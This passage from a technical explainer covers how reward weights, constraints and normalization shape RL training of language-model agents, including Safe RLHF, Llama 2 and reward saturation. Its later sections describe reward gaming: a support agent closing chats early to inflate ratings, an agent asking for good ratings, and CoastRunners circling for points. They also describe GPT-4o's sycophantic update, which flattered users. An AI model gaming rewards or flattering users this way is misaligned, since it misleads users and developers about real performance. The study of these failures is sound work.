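Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. Each $K$ is a constant that sets the strength of its term. With $K_P = 4$, the proportional term adds 0.12 to the support agent's multiplier at a rate of 5%, adds nothing at 2% and subtracts 0.04 at 1%. It shrinks as soon as the rate improves, while the integral term keeps growing until the rate reaches the limit. The total penalty therefore peaks slightly before the agent reaches the limit and falls faster afterwards than it would with the integral term alone. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost crosses the limit.

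A faster multiplier also reduces oscillation. In one robot task, a rate of 0.1 for the integral term removed the cycles, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. A rate of 0.001 with a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the reward high. Proofs that the method converges have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, but many versions of the agent may break the limit before a slow multiplier takes full effect.

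Noise adds to the problem for a language-model agent. With 256 rollouts per batch and a true rate of 2%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so much of the multiplier's movement is due to chance. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models on images and text, uses a moving average of the cost. The averaging steadies the multiplier but further delays its response.

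The limit does not depend on the units of the primary reward, but the controller's settings do. If the task reward becomes ten times as large, the multiplier must also become ten times as large, which takes longer if the controller adjusts it at the same speed. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, and learning then looked nearly the same when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

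### Limits out of reach

If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. Suppose an automatic check wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies. The agent then can't meet a limit of 2% unless it learns to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms. At $\eta = 2$, the excess of one percentage point raises the multiplier by 0.02 per update, or by 20 over a thousand updates. By then the task reward has little effect, and the agent may learn to hand every ticket to a human.

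A cap prevents this runaway. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in clinical work, uses constrained training with a multiplier on safety, where the main concern is failing to escalate a serious case. It caps the multiplier at 6 to keep it from growing large and destabilizing training. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed weight of 6, and the agent is not guaranteed to meet the limit. *SPPID* (2026) analyses the same kind of controller for general optimization problems and includes an anti-windup version, which stops error from accumulating when it can have no further effect.

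Neither remedy makes the limit attainable. If the multiplier keeps climbing while the cost stays flat, the developer should check the cost measure or relax the limit. A short run beforehand that trains on the cost alone would give an idea of how low the cost can go.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023) brought constrained training to chat models. Labelers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model, while the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is.

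The safety marks were essential, because a limit needs a fixed zero and comparisons alone do not supply one. Dai and colleagues therefore added to the usual comparison loss, for each response $y$, the term

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(y)\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost score and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Fitting this term pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. When they used the scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

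Safe RLHF first set the goal that every response should have a cost, or harm score, of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the paper relaxed the goal to a limit on the average cost, with an adjustable margin. The team then trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses.

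Harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons against Alpaca-7B and about 80% of harmlessness comparisons. These gains come from the whole procedure, including new labels and new attack prompts in each round, so they do not measure the multiplier's separate contribution.

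Dai and colleagues came closer to answering that question when they compared their adaptive weight with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The three highest and two lowest improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive version when GPT-4 was used as the judge. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same best policy, provided the KL penalty makes that policy unique. So the adaptive version's advantage came either from a weight not among the seven or from changing the weight during training, and the experiment does not separate the two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) later returned to a fixed penalty, which cannot oscillate but whose size someone has to choose.

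The cost model also made mistakes. It classified 85% to 96% of test responses correctly, depending on the round. Because the limit applied to the model's scores, only the human labels could show how much harm remained.

### Rewards that stop being useful

A limit can also keep a reward from rising too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for each reward's "proxy point", their term for the level beyond which a higher score no longer means better text.

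Their agent was GPT-2, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap with the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. To measure quality independently, they averaged several other automatic metrics of wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, this quality score rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, Moskovitz and colleagues also fitted a surface to the quality score as a function of both. The pair of reward levels at its peak differed from the two found separately and worked better as targets.

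They then reversed the usual objective, making closeness to the original model the agent's main goal and each reward a constraint. In one version, each reward had to reach its proxy point; in a second, it had to match the point exactly. The multiplier can become negative in the second version, so training lowers a reward that has risen too high. To keep training stable, they bounded the multipliers between 0 and 1 in the first version and between −1 and 1 in the second.

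Averaged over five seeds, both versions ended with higher quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the exact version did slightly better of the two. The comparison was fair in that each approach had ten preliminary runs to choose its weights or find its proxy points. The exact version also held up better when training ran three times as long. A third version, which maximized the weighted rewards while keeping each one below its proxy point, did less well, probably because training was unstable.

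The thresholds had to be accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower, and when they were 10% too high, the agent pursued the rewards past the point where they were useful, which reduced quality. Moskovitz and colleagues could also search for the thresholds within a single run of twice the usual length, though the search sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

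They name the method's need for a trustworthy measure of quality as a weakness. In their experiment, they used automatic metrics to measure quality, and no people judged the text. They also point out that theory guarantees convergence only for the average over training, not for the final policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method with a language-model reward and a separate "gold" model as the measure of quality. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative result.

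### Switching and pass-or-fail rules

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a threshold without any multiplier. Each response had a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, and training used only one of them:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s, & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This method needs no weight between safety and helpfulness, but the threshold controls much of the same tradeoff. At a threshold of 0.15, the filter caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set, and 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe. On prompts without a tag, the unsafe responses it missed would be scored on helpfulness alone. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, but also more harmless ones.

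The rule also treats the two scores as if they were on one scale. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe reply that scores 0.14 on safety gets a higher reward than a safe but useless reply that scores 0.05 on helpfulness. Conditioning the helpfulness reward on the safety check would avoid this if failing replies always scored lowest.

A year later, *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, replaced the single threshold with a set of pass-or-fail checks called a Mixture of Judges. Some judges are simple programs and others are language models. The answer to a mathematics problem must be correct, and the model must not refuse a harmless chat prompt. A response that fails any check goes into the negative group. In two of the paper's three algorithms, training makes passing responses with high rewards more likely and failing responses with low rewards less likely. The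 third trains only on passing responses with high rewards.

Their method doesn't use a multiplier, so developers don't have to tune one or worry about it lagging. Each task also has its own prompts, reward model, judges and settings, much as in Meta's later training on heart reactions. This avoids adding conflicting rewards on the same prompt, though the developer still has to decide how much training each task gets.

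Starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method beat PPO by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult questions, 7.4% on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 and 5% on the coding test HumanEval. PPO's coding scores dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, while the new method's kept improving. The gains cannot be credited to the constraints alone, because the judges, the algorithms and the separation of tasks also changed. A judge given the correct answer also supplies information that a reward model trained on preferences may lack.

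### Constrained agents trained with GRPO

Since 2025, much of the work on constrained training has used GRPO. Its normalization can cancel a multiplier like any other weight, so raising the multiplier does nothing in groups where every rollout fails the task. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) brings multipliers into GRPO. *GPAgentBench-2K* uses this method and describes it as standardizing the primary reward and each cost separately within the group, then combining them with the current multipliers. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots that are controlled by vision-language models and practise in a learned simulation of their surroundings. It argues that a fixed penalty makes the trade-off too sensitive to a hand-chosen weight.

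Separate normalization makes the effective weight on the raw cost vary from group to group, as in GDPO, so the final multiplier $\lambda$ is no longer a fixed exchange rate between reward and cost. The feedback loop compensates for this on average, because the developer measures the limit in raw cost and the multiplier keeps changing until the agent meets that limit.

The weight cannot restore differences in severity that are lost when costs are standardized. In a group of eight rollouts with one violation, the violating rollout's standardized cost is 2.65 whether its raw cost is 1 or 100. Training therefore pushes the agent away from a small policy breach as strongly as from a dangerous repair instruction. Dividing the cost by a fixed constant instead would keep the difference.

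### Length limits that adapt

Length is convenient to limit because it is easy to measure in tokens. In *Leash* (2025), the designer sets a target length for a reasoning model. The penalty rises when the average response is longer than the target and falls when it is shorter, within fixed bounds.

*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) puts the requirement on accuracy instead. Its length penalty increases while accuracy stays above a reference level and decreases when accuracy falls below it. The reference can be the model's own accuracy before shortening, so the developer does not have to guess how many tokens a problem needs. In NVIDIA's length experiment, every fixed weight on the ordinary length reward reduced accuracy. If accuracy had also fallen during training, a rule of this kind would have kept lowering the weight.

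However, the penalty keeps growing as long as accuracy is above the reference level, so training can trade every improvement in accuracy for shorter answers. A developer who also wants the model to become more accurate has to set the reference level above the starting accuracy, without knowing how accurate training could make the model.

A single target for all prompts also ignores differences in difficulty. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate target for each problem, the median length of the correct responses in the group. If three correct responses have 800, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens, the target is 1,000, and a 1,500-token response gets a penalty of 0.5 times the penalty strength. The method concentrates the penalty on the least useful reasoning steps. But the target changes as the model's responses change. Unless the correct responses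 are all about equally long, some exceed the median and are penalized, so the pressure to shorten continues even after responses are short enough for any practical purpose.

Other methods use the success rate. *CODA* (2026) describes ASRR, which applies a length penalty only past a threshold and strengthens it as more of the group's responses succeed. According to *CODA*, this shortens answers to easy questions without giving the saved compute to hard ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a bonus to correct answers below a target length. One variant also rewards wrong answers for exceeding that length, which encourages longer attempts at unsolved problems. *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) reuses the algorithm behind the Mixture of Judges and adds a constraint on the share of the output that may come from a given group of responses.

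The user can also set the limit. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a method called LCPO writes the permitted number of tokens into the prompt and rewards the model for keeping to it. The developer then doesn't have to choose one length for everyone.

### Whether limits are easier to state

The main argument for limits is that people find them easier to state than weights, which is clearly true for some goals. A support manager can discuss whether up to 2% of replies may contain an unauthorized promise, and can check afterwards whether the agent stayed within that limit. The manager can't discuss a weight of 0.56 in the same way, and that weight would have to change if someone rescaled the task reward.

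The advantage is smaller when the limit applies to a learned score. Nobody knows from experience whether predicted satisfaction should be at least 0.70 or 0.75, or whether a KL divergence of 6 is better than 8. Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten runs to find their thresholds, as many as they used to choose fixed weights. Errors of 10% in the thresholds made the results worse.

Choosing a limit requires a judgement about trade-offs, even when the limit is in familiar units. If the agent can reach 2% with little loss in solved tickets, but reaching 1% would reduce solved tickets by a tenth, the company would want to know that before choosing. The multiplier gives the trade-off only near the current limit, so the developer may have to train at several limits, which is again a sweep. However, evenly spaced limits produce evenly spaced outcomes, whereas equal steps in a weight can produce nearly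 identical agents or very different ones.

A limit also gives the agent no reward for doing better than required. If the agent makes unauthorized promises in 1% of replies before training and the limit is 2%, the multiplier falls to zero and the rate may double during training. Above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, however small the excess. Few companies see such a sharp difference between 1.9% and 2.1%. A small fixed penalty alongside the multiplier would give the agent a reason to lower the rate even below the limit.

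### What an average permits

The limits in Safe RLHF and most of its successors apply to an average over prompts and responses, which can hide failures concentrated in a few kinds of prompts. Suppose 95% of tickets are routine and never lead to an unauthorized promise, while 5% come from insistent customers and lead to one 40% of the time. The overall rate is 2%. If insistent customers later send 10% of tickets, the rate doubles even though the agent hasn't changed. Separate limits for each kind of ticket would expose the problem, but each limit needs its own multiplier and enough rollouts to measure the rate for that kind of ticket.

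A limit on average cost can also obscure how severe the breaches are. If a minor breach costs 1 and a dangerous repair instruction costs 100, a limit of 0.02 allows one minor breach in 50 replies or one dangerous instruction in 5,000. An agent that sends 50,000 messages a day could send ten dangerous instructions daily and still meet the limit. If the cost model gives unbounded scores, negative scores on safe responses can also offset positive scores on harmful ones. A policy whose responses all score −1 has the same average as one that scores −2 on 90% of responses and +8 on the rest, though the second is harmful a tenth of the time.

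*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that replace its limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both address real weaknesses, but rare events remain hard to measure. To be 95% confident that dangerous instructions appear in fewer than one reply in 5,000, a developer needs about 15,000 rollouts without any. At 256 rollouts per batch, most batches would contain no examples, and the multiplier would drift downwards between the few that did.

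A company can use a check outside the reward to block actions that must never happen. The clinical agents in *GPAgentBench-2K* can choose only actions that the environment allows in the current situation. The support company could have its payment system reject any refund above the agent's authority, whatever the agent has learned. It could then use the 2% limit for promises in text, which a payment system can't block.

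## How the influence of a term drifts over training and releases

A reward's effective influence can change even while its weight stays at 0.5 for a whole run or over several releases. The influence depends on how widely the reward varies between rollouts, which other rewards are in the total, and which prompts the agent gets. By contrast, when a schedule, a gradient rule or a limit on a cost changes a weight, the new value appears in the training log.

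A term's weight and influence can even move in different directions. Suppose the share of tickets that the support agent solves rises from 50% to 90% (all figures for the support agent are invented). If the task reward is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Raising the task weight from 1 to 1.67 over the same period would just keep the weighted reward's spread constant, but a developer who watched only the weights would think the task had gained priority.

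### Saturation

A reward is saturated when almost every rollout earns it, which can happen very early for easy rewards. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write peer reviews of papers and rebuttals to them. Its rewards for correct format and tool use reached their ceiling within 100 steps, while factual grounding kept improving up to step 800. The easy reward is sometimes one a developer would not expect. In the tool-calling run that He and colleagues examined, correctness levelled off before format did.

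The normalization affects how quickly a saturated reward loses influence. The table is for a pass-or-fail reward and 16 rollouts per prompt, each with the same chance of passing.

| Pass rate | Variance of the raw reward, compared with a 50% pass rate | Groups in which the reward varies at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 36% | 81% |
| 99% | 4% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

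When rewards are simply added together, each one's influence depends on its raw variance, so a format check that 99% of replies pass has little effect as long as the other rewards still vary. Wang proved a version of this for the household agents' prediction reward, whose contribution to the advantage vanishes once its spread is small compared with that of the other terms. A reward can therefore dominate the advantage early in a run and contribute nothing later at the same weight. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* claims that saturated objectives keep receiving equal gradient updates, but equal weights do not give rewards equal influence.

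The claim is closer to true under GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately and so restores the reward's full variance in every group with at least one failure. If 15 of 16 replies pass the format check, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the one failing reply scores −3.87 on format and the others score +0.26.

Suppose eight of the 16 replies solve the customer's problem, and the badly formatted reply is one of them. Its normalized task score is +1, so with equal weights its total is −2.87. A well-formatted reply that doesn't solve the problem gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. Training pushes the agent away from the useful reply almost four times as hard as from the useless one. In a plain sum of the raw rewards, both replies would total 1 and get the same advantage.

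The penalty for a lone failure also grows with the size of the group. It is $\sqrt{G-1}$ for $G$ rollouts, so increasing the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 64 triples the penalty, from 2.65 to 7.94, even if the developer changes no weights.

Continuous scores keep varying slightly even after a reward saturates, and normalizing each reward separately can make this noise outweigh the reward that the model is still learning. He et al. give an example with four rollouts, where only the first has any success on the reward still being learned. The other reward is saturated, but noise puts the first rollout 0.05 below the average and the second 0.05 above it. After separate normalization, the first rollout totals 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32 and the second −0.58 + 1.41 = 0.83, so the second wrongly ranks first.

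### Lowering the weight of a mastered reward

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep GDPO's separate normalization but shrink the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, computes for each reward $k$

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^\gamma,$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the batch average and $\gamma$ sets how strongly saturation counts. If the 16 replies above are typical of their batch, $s$ is 0.5 for the task and 0.94 for format. With $\gamma = 0.75$, equal weights of 1 become 0.59 and 0.125. The useful but badly formatted reply now totals +0.11, so training makes it more likely. Wang and colleagues derive the value of $\gamma$ at which such a sign change happens, which is 0.65 in this case.

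SA-MRPO and GDPO were compared on small models trained on mathematics with rewards for correctness and length, and in some runs for format. Models trained with SA-MRPO were more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. They also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15, though never in more than 1.7% of responses. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

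A second experiment used two or three runs for most methods. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for correctness and brevity.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

Results varied between runs by about one to two points, so SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is uncertain, but its lead over GDPO is not. Part of the lead over GDPO comes from allowing longer responses, but GRPO's responses were about as long as SA-MRPO's and far less accurate, so length does not fully explain it. The results fit the view that an easy reward kept too much influence after the model had mastered it.

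A reward may still be needed after the agent has learned to earn it. If 99% of the support agent's replies are safe, SA-MRPO cuts the safety weight to about 3% of its original value, and nothing in the method requires the agent to stay safe, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that a reward can be below its maximum and still have little room to improve. A satisfaction predictor that never scores a reply above 0.8 would keep at least 30% of its original weight however good the replies became.

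### Dilution

Adding rewards weakens the ones already there. If the support agent's task reward has a weight of 1.0 and predicted satisfaction has 0.2, the task reward has 83% of the total weight. Adding one more auxiliary reward at 0.2 reduces that share to 71%, and adding three instead of one reduces it to 56%.

These figures overstate how much influence the task loses when the rewards are unrelated. With equal spreads and no correlations, the variance formula gives the task an effective influence of 96% with one auxiliary reward and 86% with four. But auxiliary rewards are often high for the same replies. If the four have correlations of 0.8 with one another, the task's influence falls to 65%.

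Testing each addition separately can miss the problem. For example, a candid reply might tell a customer that misuse broke the appliance, while a flattering reply blames bad luck. The candid reply scores 0.5 higher on the task, but every auxiliary reward scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. Each auxiliary reward, at a weight of 0.2, therefore reduces the candid reply's lead by 0.16. With satisfaction as the only auxiliary reward, the lead is 0.34. Three teams each test one further reward alongside satisfaction and find that the candid reply still leads by 0.18. When the company combines all four rewards, the flattering reply leads by 0.14.

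### New users, new reward models and old ratings

The prompts can change while the reward functions stay the same. Suppose the support agent solves household tickets in 50% of its attempts, and the company starts serving businesses, whose tickets the agent solves in only 10%. With eight independent rollouts per ticket, all eight fail on 0.4% of household tickets and 43% of business tickets. When all eight fail, the auxiliary rewards supply the whole GRPO signal, whatever their weights.

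Retraining a reward model can change the spread of its scores. At a satisfaction weight of 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.2 for the task and 0.1 for satisfaction, satisfaction has 8% of the influence if the two are uncorrelated. If a new predictor's satisfaction scores spread twice as widely, that share would rise to 26%, even if the new predictor ranked every pair of replies as the old one did. Normalizing each term separately prevents this kind of drift.

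Ratings can also go out of date. A predictor trained on ratings from a period of long waiting times may have learned that customers value speed most. Once every reply arrives quickly, they may care more about whether the advice is right. The predictor's share of the variance could stay the same, so only fresh ratings would show that the company was now rewarding the agent for the wrong thing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

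The best-known case of a weakened primary reward is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out to ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory had a broad effect.

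The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm, and began a full rollback the next day.

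This fits the pattern of dilution, in which changes that are harmless individually cause harm together. But OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no weights. The thumbs reward might have caused most of the harm by itself because its weight was too high, or the changes to memory and data might have mattered more than OpenAI suggested. Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reported no such runs.

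The A/B tests were also a weak check on this change. They counted thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. Better ratings in the tests could mean that the training had worked, without showing that higher ratings were a good goal.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The later account adds that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. An agreeable reply does little damage when someone wants a film recommendation, but it could do a great deal when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication. The same reward for agreeable replies may therefore have become more harmful as people's use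 of ChatGPT changed, though OpenAI does not show that this happened.

### Goblins in later models

A reward can also change a model's behavior on prompts where the developer doesn't apply it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a habit of the company's models to training for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language. A reward for matching that personality also favored metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

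The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Without the comparison within tasks, the higher scores might have reflected only that the words appeared mostly in tasks that scored well for unrelated reasons. The report does not include the size of the score differences.

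OpenAI also tracked the words over training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings, although training had applied the reward only with the instructions. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred to responses without them. Another cause acting on both settings could produce the same pattern, but the audit gives good reason to suspect the Nerdy reward.

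Training on earlier models' outputs then carried the habit into GPT-5.5. Developers often train a new model to imitate selected responses from earlier ones, and OpenAI found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had by then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, the company instructed its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins or gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also bans raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

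The Nerdy reward's effect spread, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the reward's weight or its share of the training signal rose. Setting the weight to zero would not have removed the habit from GPT-5.5, because the model could still learn it from the reused responses. If the support company rewards a jokey tone for one brand and trains its next agent on the current agent's transcripts, it should check the other brands' transcripts for jokes.

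### Logging each reward's influence

A developer can catch saturation and dilution by logging each reward's share of the advantage variance at every step, along with its weight and average score. Within a group, this share is the reward's effective influence. GRPO gives practically the same advantage variance to every group in which the combined reward varies, so a reward's average share over those groups is also its share for the batch. Under GDPO, the calculation uses the normalized rewards.

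*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) tracked several rewards that converged at different times and fluctuated widely from step to step. It bases its reweighting on the last ten steps to balance steadiness with quick response. The same window would be a reasonable starting point for a log.

Some evidence suggests that such measurements expose problems that the total hides. Joarder and colleagues split the gradient by reward and showed that the reward for the model's confidence was dominating the reward for agreement among its answers. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which the total reward climbs steadily because the model has learned the required format, while accuracy stays at zero. Averaging each reward separately reveals this at once. But neither example shows that logging these measurements would have kept a run from failing.

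Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, built an alarm on the same idea. Their preference model scores responses on three learned dimensions, which they associate roughly with contrasts such as factual accuracy against fluency. During training they compute each dimension's share $\alpha_l$ of the variance in the scores and compare the shares with those at the start:

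$$D(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(t)} \ln\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

Suppose the support agent's task, satisfaction and brevity rewards begin with shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and later have shares of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. $D$ rises from 0 to 0.11. Once $D$ passes a threshold, the controller strengthens the KL penalty and adjusts the reward weights. For each reward, it divides the old share by the new one and raises the result to a power. It then rescales these multipliers to an average of 1 and applies them to the weights. With a power of 0.5, the satisfaction weight would fall by 27% and the task weight rise by 23%.

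Umer and colleagues' model won 56.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for a model trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model. But their method also changes the reward model and normalizes each dimension separately, so the gap does not isolate the alarm's effect.

The controller also raises a reward's weight when its share falls, whereas SA-MRPO lowers the weight of a reward that is near its maximum. Either response can be right, depending on why the share fell. A safety reward, for example, may have lost variance because nearly all replies are now safe, or because nearly all are unsafe in the same way. These two cases have the same share but different average scores.

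### Fixed test prompts

If the prompts change along with the agent, a developer can't tell which one changed the scores. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) therefore evaluates every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts and records the KL divergence, the spread of reward scores, the training objective and the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. The paper warns that a wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean that training is unstable, so a developer who sees the spread change has reason to read the replies before judging them.

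When the reward model is retrained, it helps to keep the replies fixed as well, by scoring the same few thousand with the old and new predictors before training the agent. If the new predictor doubles the spread between replies to the same ticket, the developer can halve the weight to compensate.

OpenAI's goblin investigation is stronger evidence for tracking behavior under controlled conditions, because the company discovered the spread by running prompts with and without the Nerdy instructions. But a fixed test covers only the behaviors someone has chosen to measure, and OpenAI began counting "goblin" and "gremlin" only after users had complained about an overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher had asked for those words to be included.

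Developers also need large tests to detect changes in rare habits. If a phrase appears in one reply in 1,000 and its rate rises by 175%, as "goblin" did, a developer needs roughly 10,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 prompts, the phrase would probably appear once or not at all in either version.

### Retesting combined changes

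Testing every combination of $k$ changes requires $2^k$ versions of the agent, or 32 for five changes. A smaller test requires only six versions for five changes: one with all the changes and one with each change left out in turn. In the example of the candid and flattering replies, the version with all three new rewards would fail. Removing any one of them would restore a lead of 0.02 for the candid reply, so the company would learn that the problem was the combined weight and not one faulty reward.

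Liu and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they retested in NVIDIA's coding experiment, where a third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate. They could see it because they measured the primary goal directly, by running tests on the code.

OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy, so testing the combined GPT-4o update did not stop the launch. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good. The support company could adopt a similar rule, under which support managers would read a sample of replies from the complete new agent and could delay its release.

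## How agents game an auxiliary reward

An agent games a reward when it raises the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to encourage. Suppose a support agent closes each chat as soon as it has sent the repair steps, so the rating form appears before the customer has tried them (all figures for the support agent are invented). Ratings go up, although some appliances still don't work. Support managers may discover this problem if they read the agent's replies before a release.

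### When gaming pays

Gaming raises the total reward when the weighted gain in the auxiliary reward exceeds the loss in the primary one:

$$w\,\Delta_{\text{aux}} > \Delta_{\text{primary}}.$$

If closing early raises satisfaction by 0.4 and lowers task success by 0.1, it increases the total reward at any satisfaction weight above $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. Closing early lowers the reward by 0.02 at a weight of 0.2 and raises it by 0.10 at a weight of 0.5. The same inequality determines whether Reply A or Reply B earns more reward, but the company could reasonably want either reply. When the agent closes early, the extra 0.4 in satisfaction comes from the timing of the form.

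The loss affects training only to the extent that the primary reward measures it. If the task scorer checks that the reply contains the right repair steps, but rarely detects that nobody confirmed the repair, it may measure a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.1. The threshold then falls to 0.05, and a developer who thought a weight of 0.2 was safe would be wrong. If the scorer measures no loss at all, closing early increases the total reward at every positive weight.

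A small weight still slows the process. In the plain policy-gradient update, the push towards early closing is proportional to the weight, so halving the weight roughly doubles the number of updates before the habit dominates. A KL penalty can also limit the habit. By Lambert's formula, training multiplies the odds of early closing by $e^{w\Delta_{\text{aux}}/\beta}$ when the task scores are equal. At a weight of 0.05, a habit found in 5% of replies before training rises only to 6% if $\beta$ is 0.1, but to 28% if $\beta$ is 0.01. GRPO can remove the delay that a small weight provides, because its normalization cancels the weight in any group where the task scores tie.

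The agent also needs to find only one trick that raises its total reward. Asking customers for a good rating might raise satisfaction by 0.2 and lower task success by 0.01, which would increase total reward at any satisfaction weight above 0.05. A weight of 0.2 is then safe only until the agent discovers this trick. Longer training and a more capable model both make such discoveries more likely.

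### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example from the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress or finishing. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Its agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

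Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how such failures depend on the agent's capability. They built nine flawed rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic control, pandemic rules and insulin dosing. They trained policies on each one and scored them on a separate true reward. To vary capability, they changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

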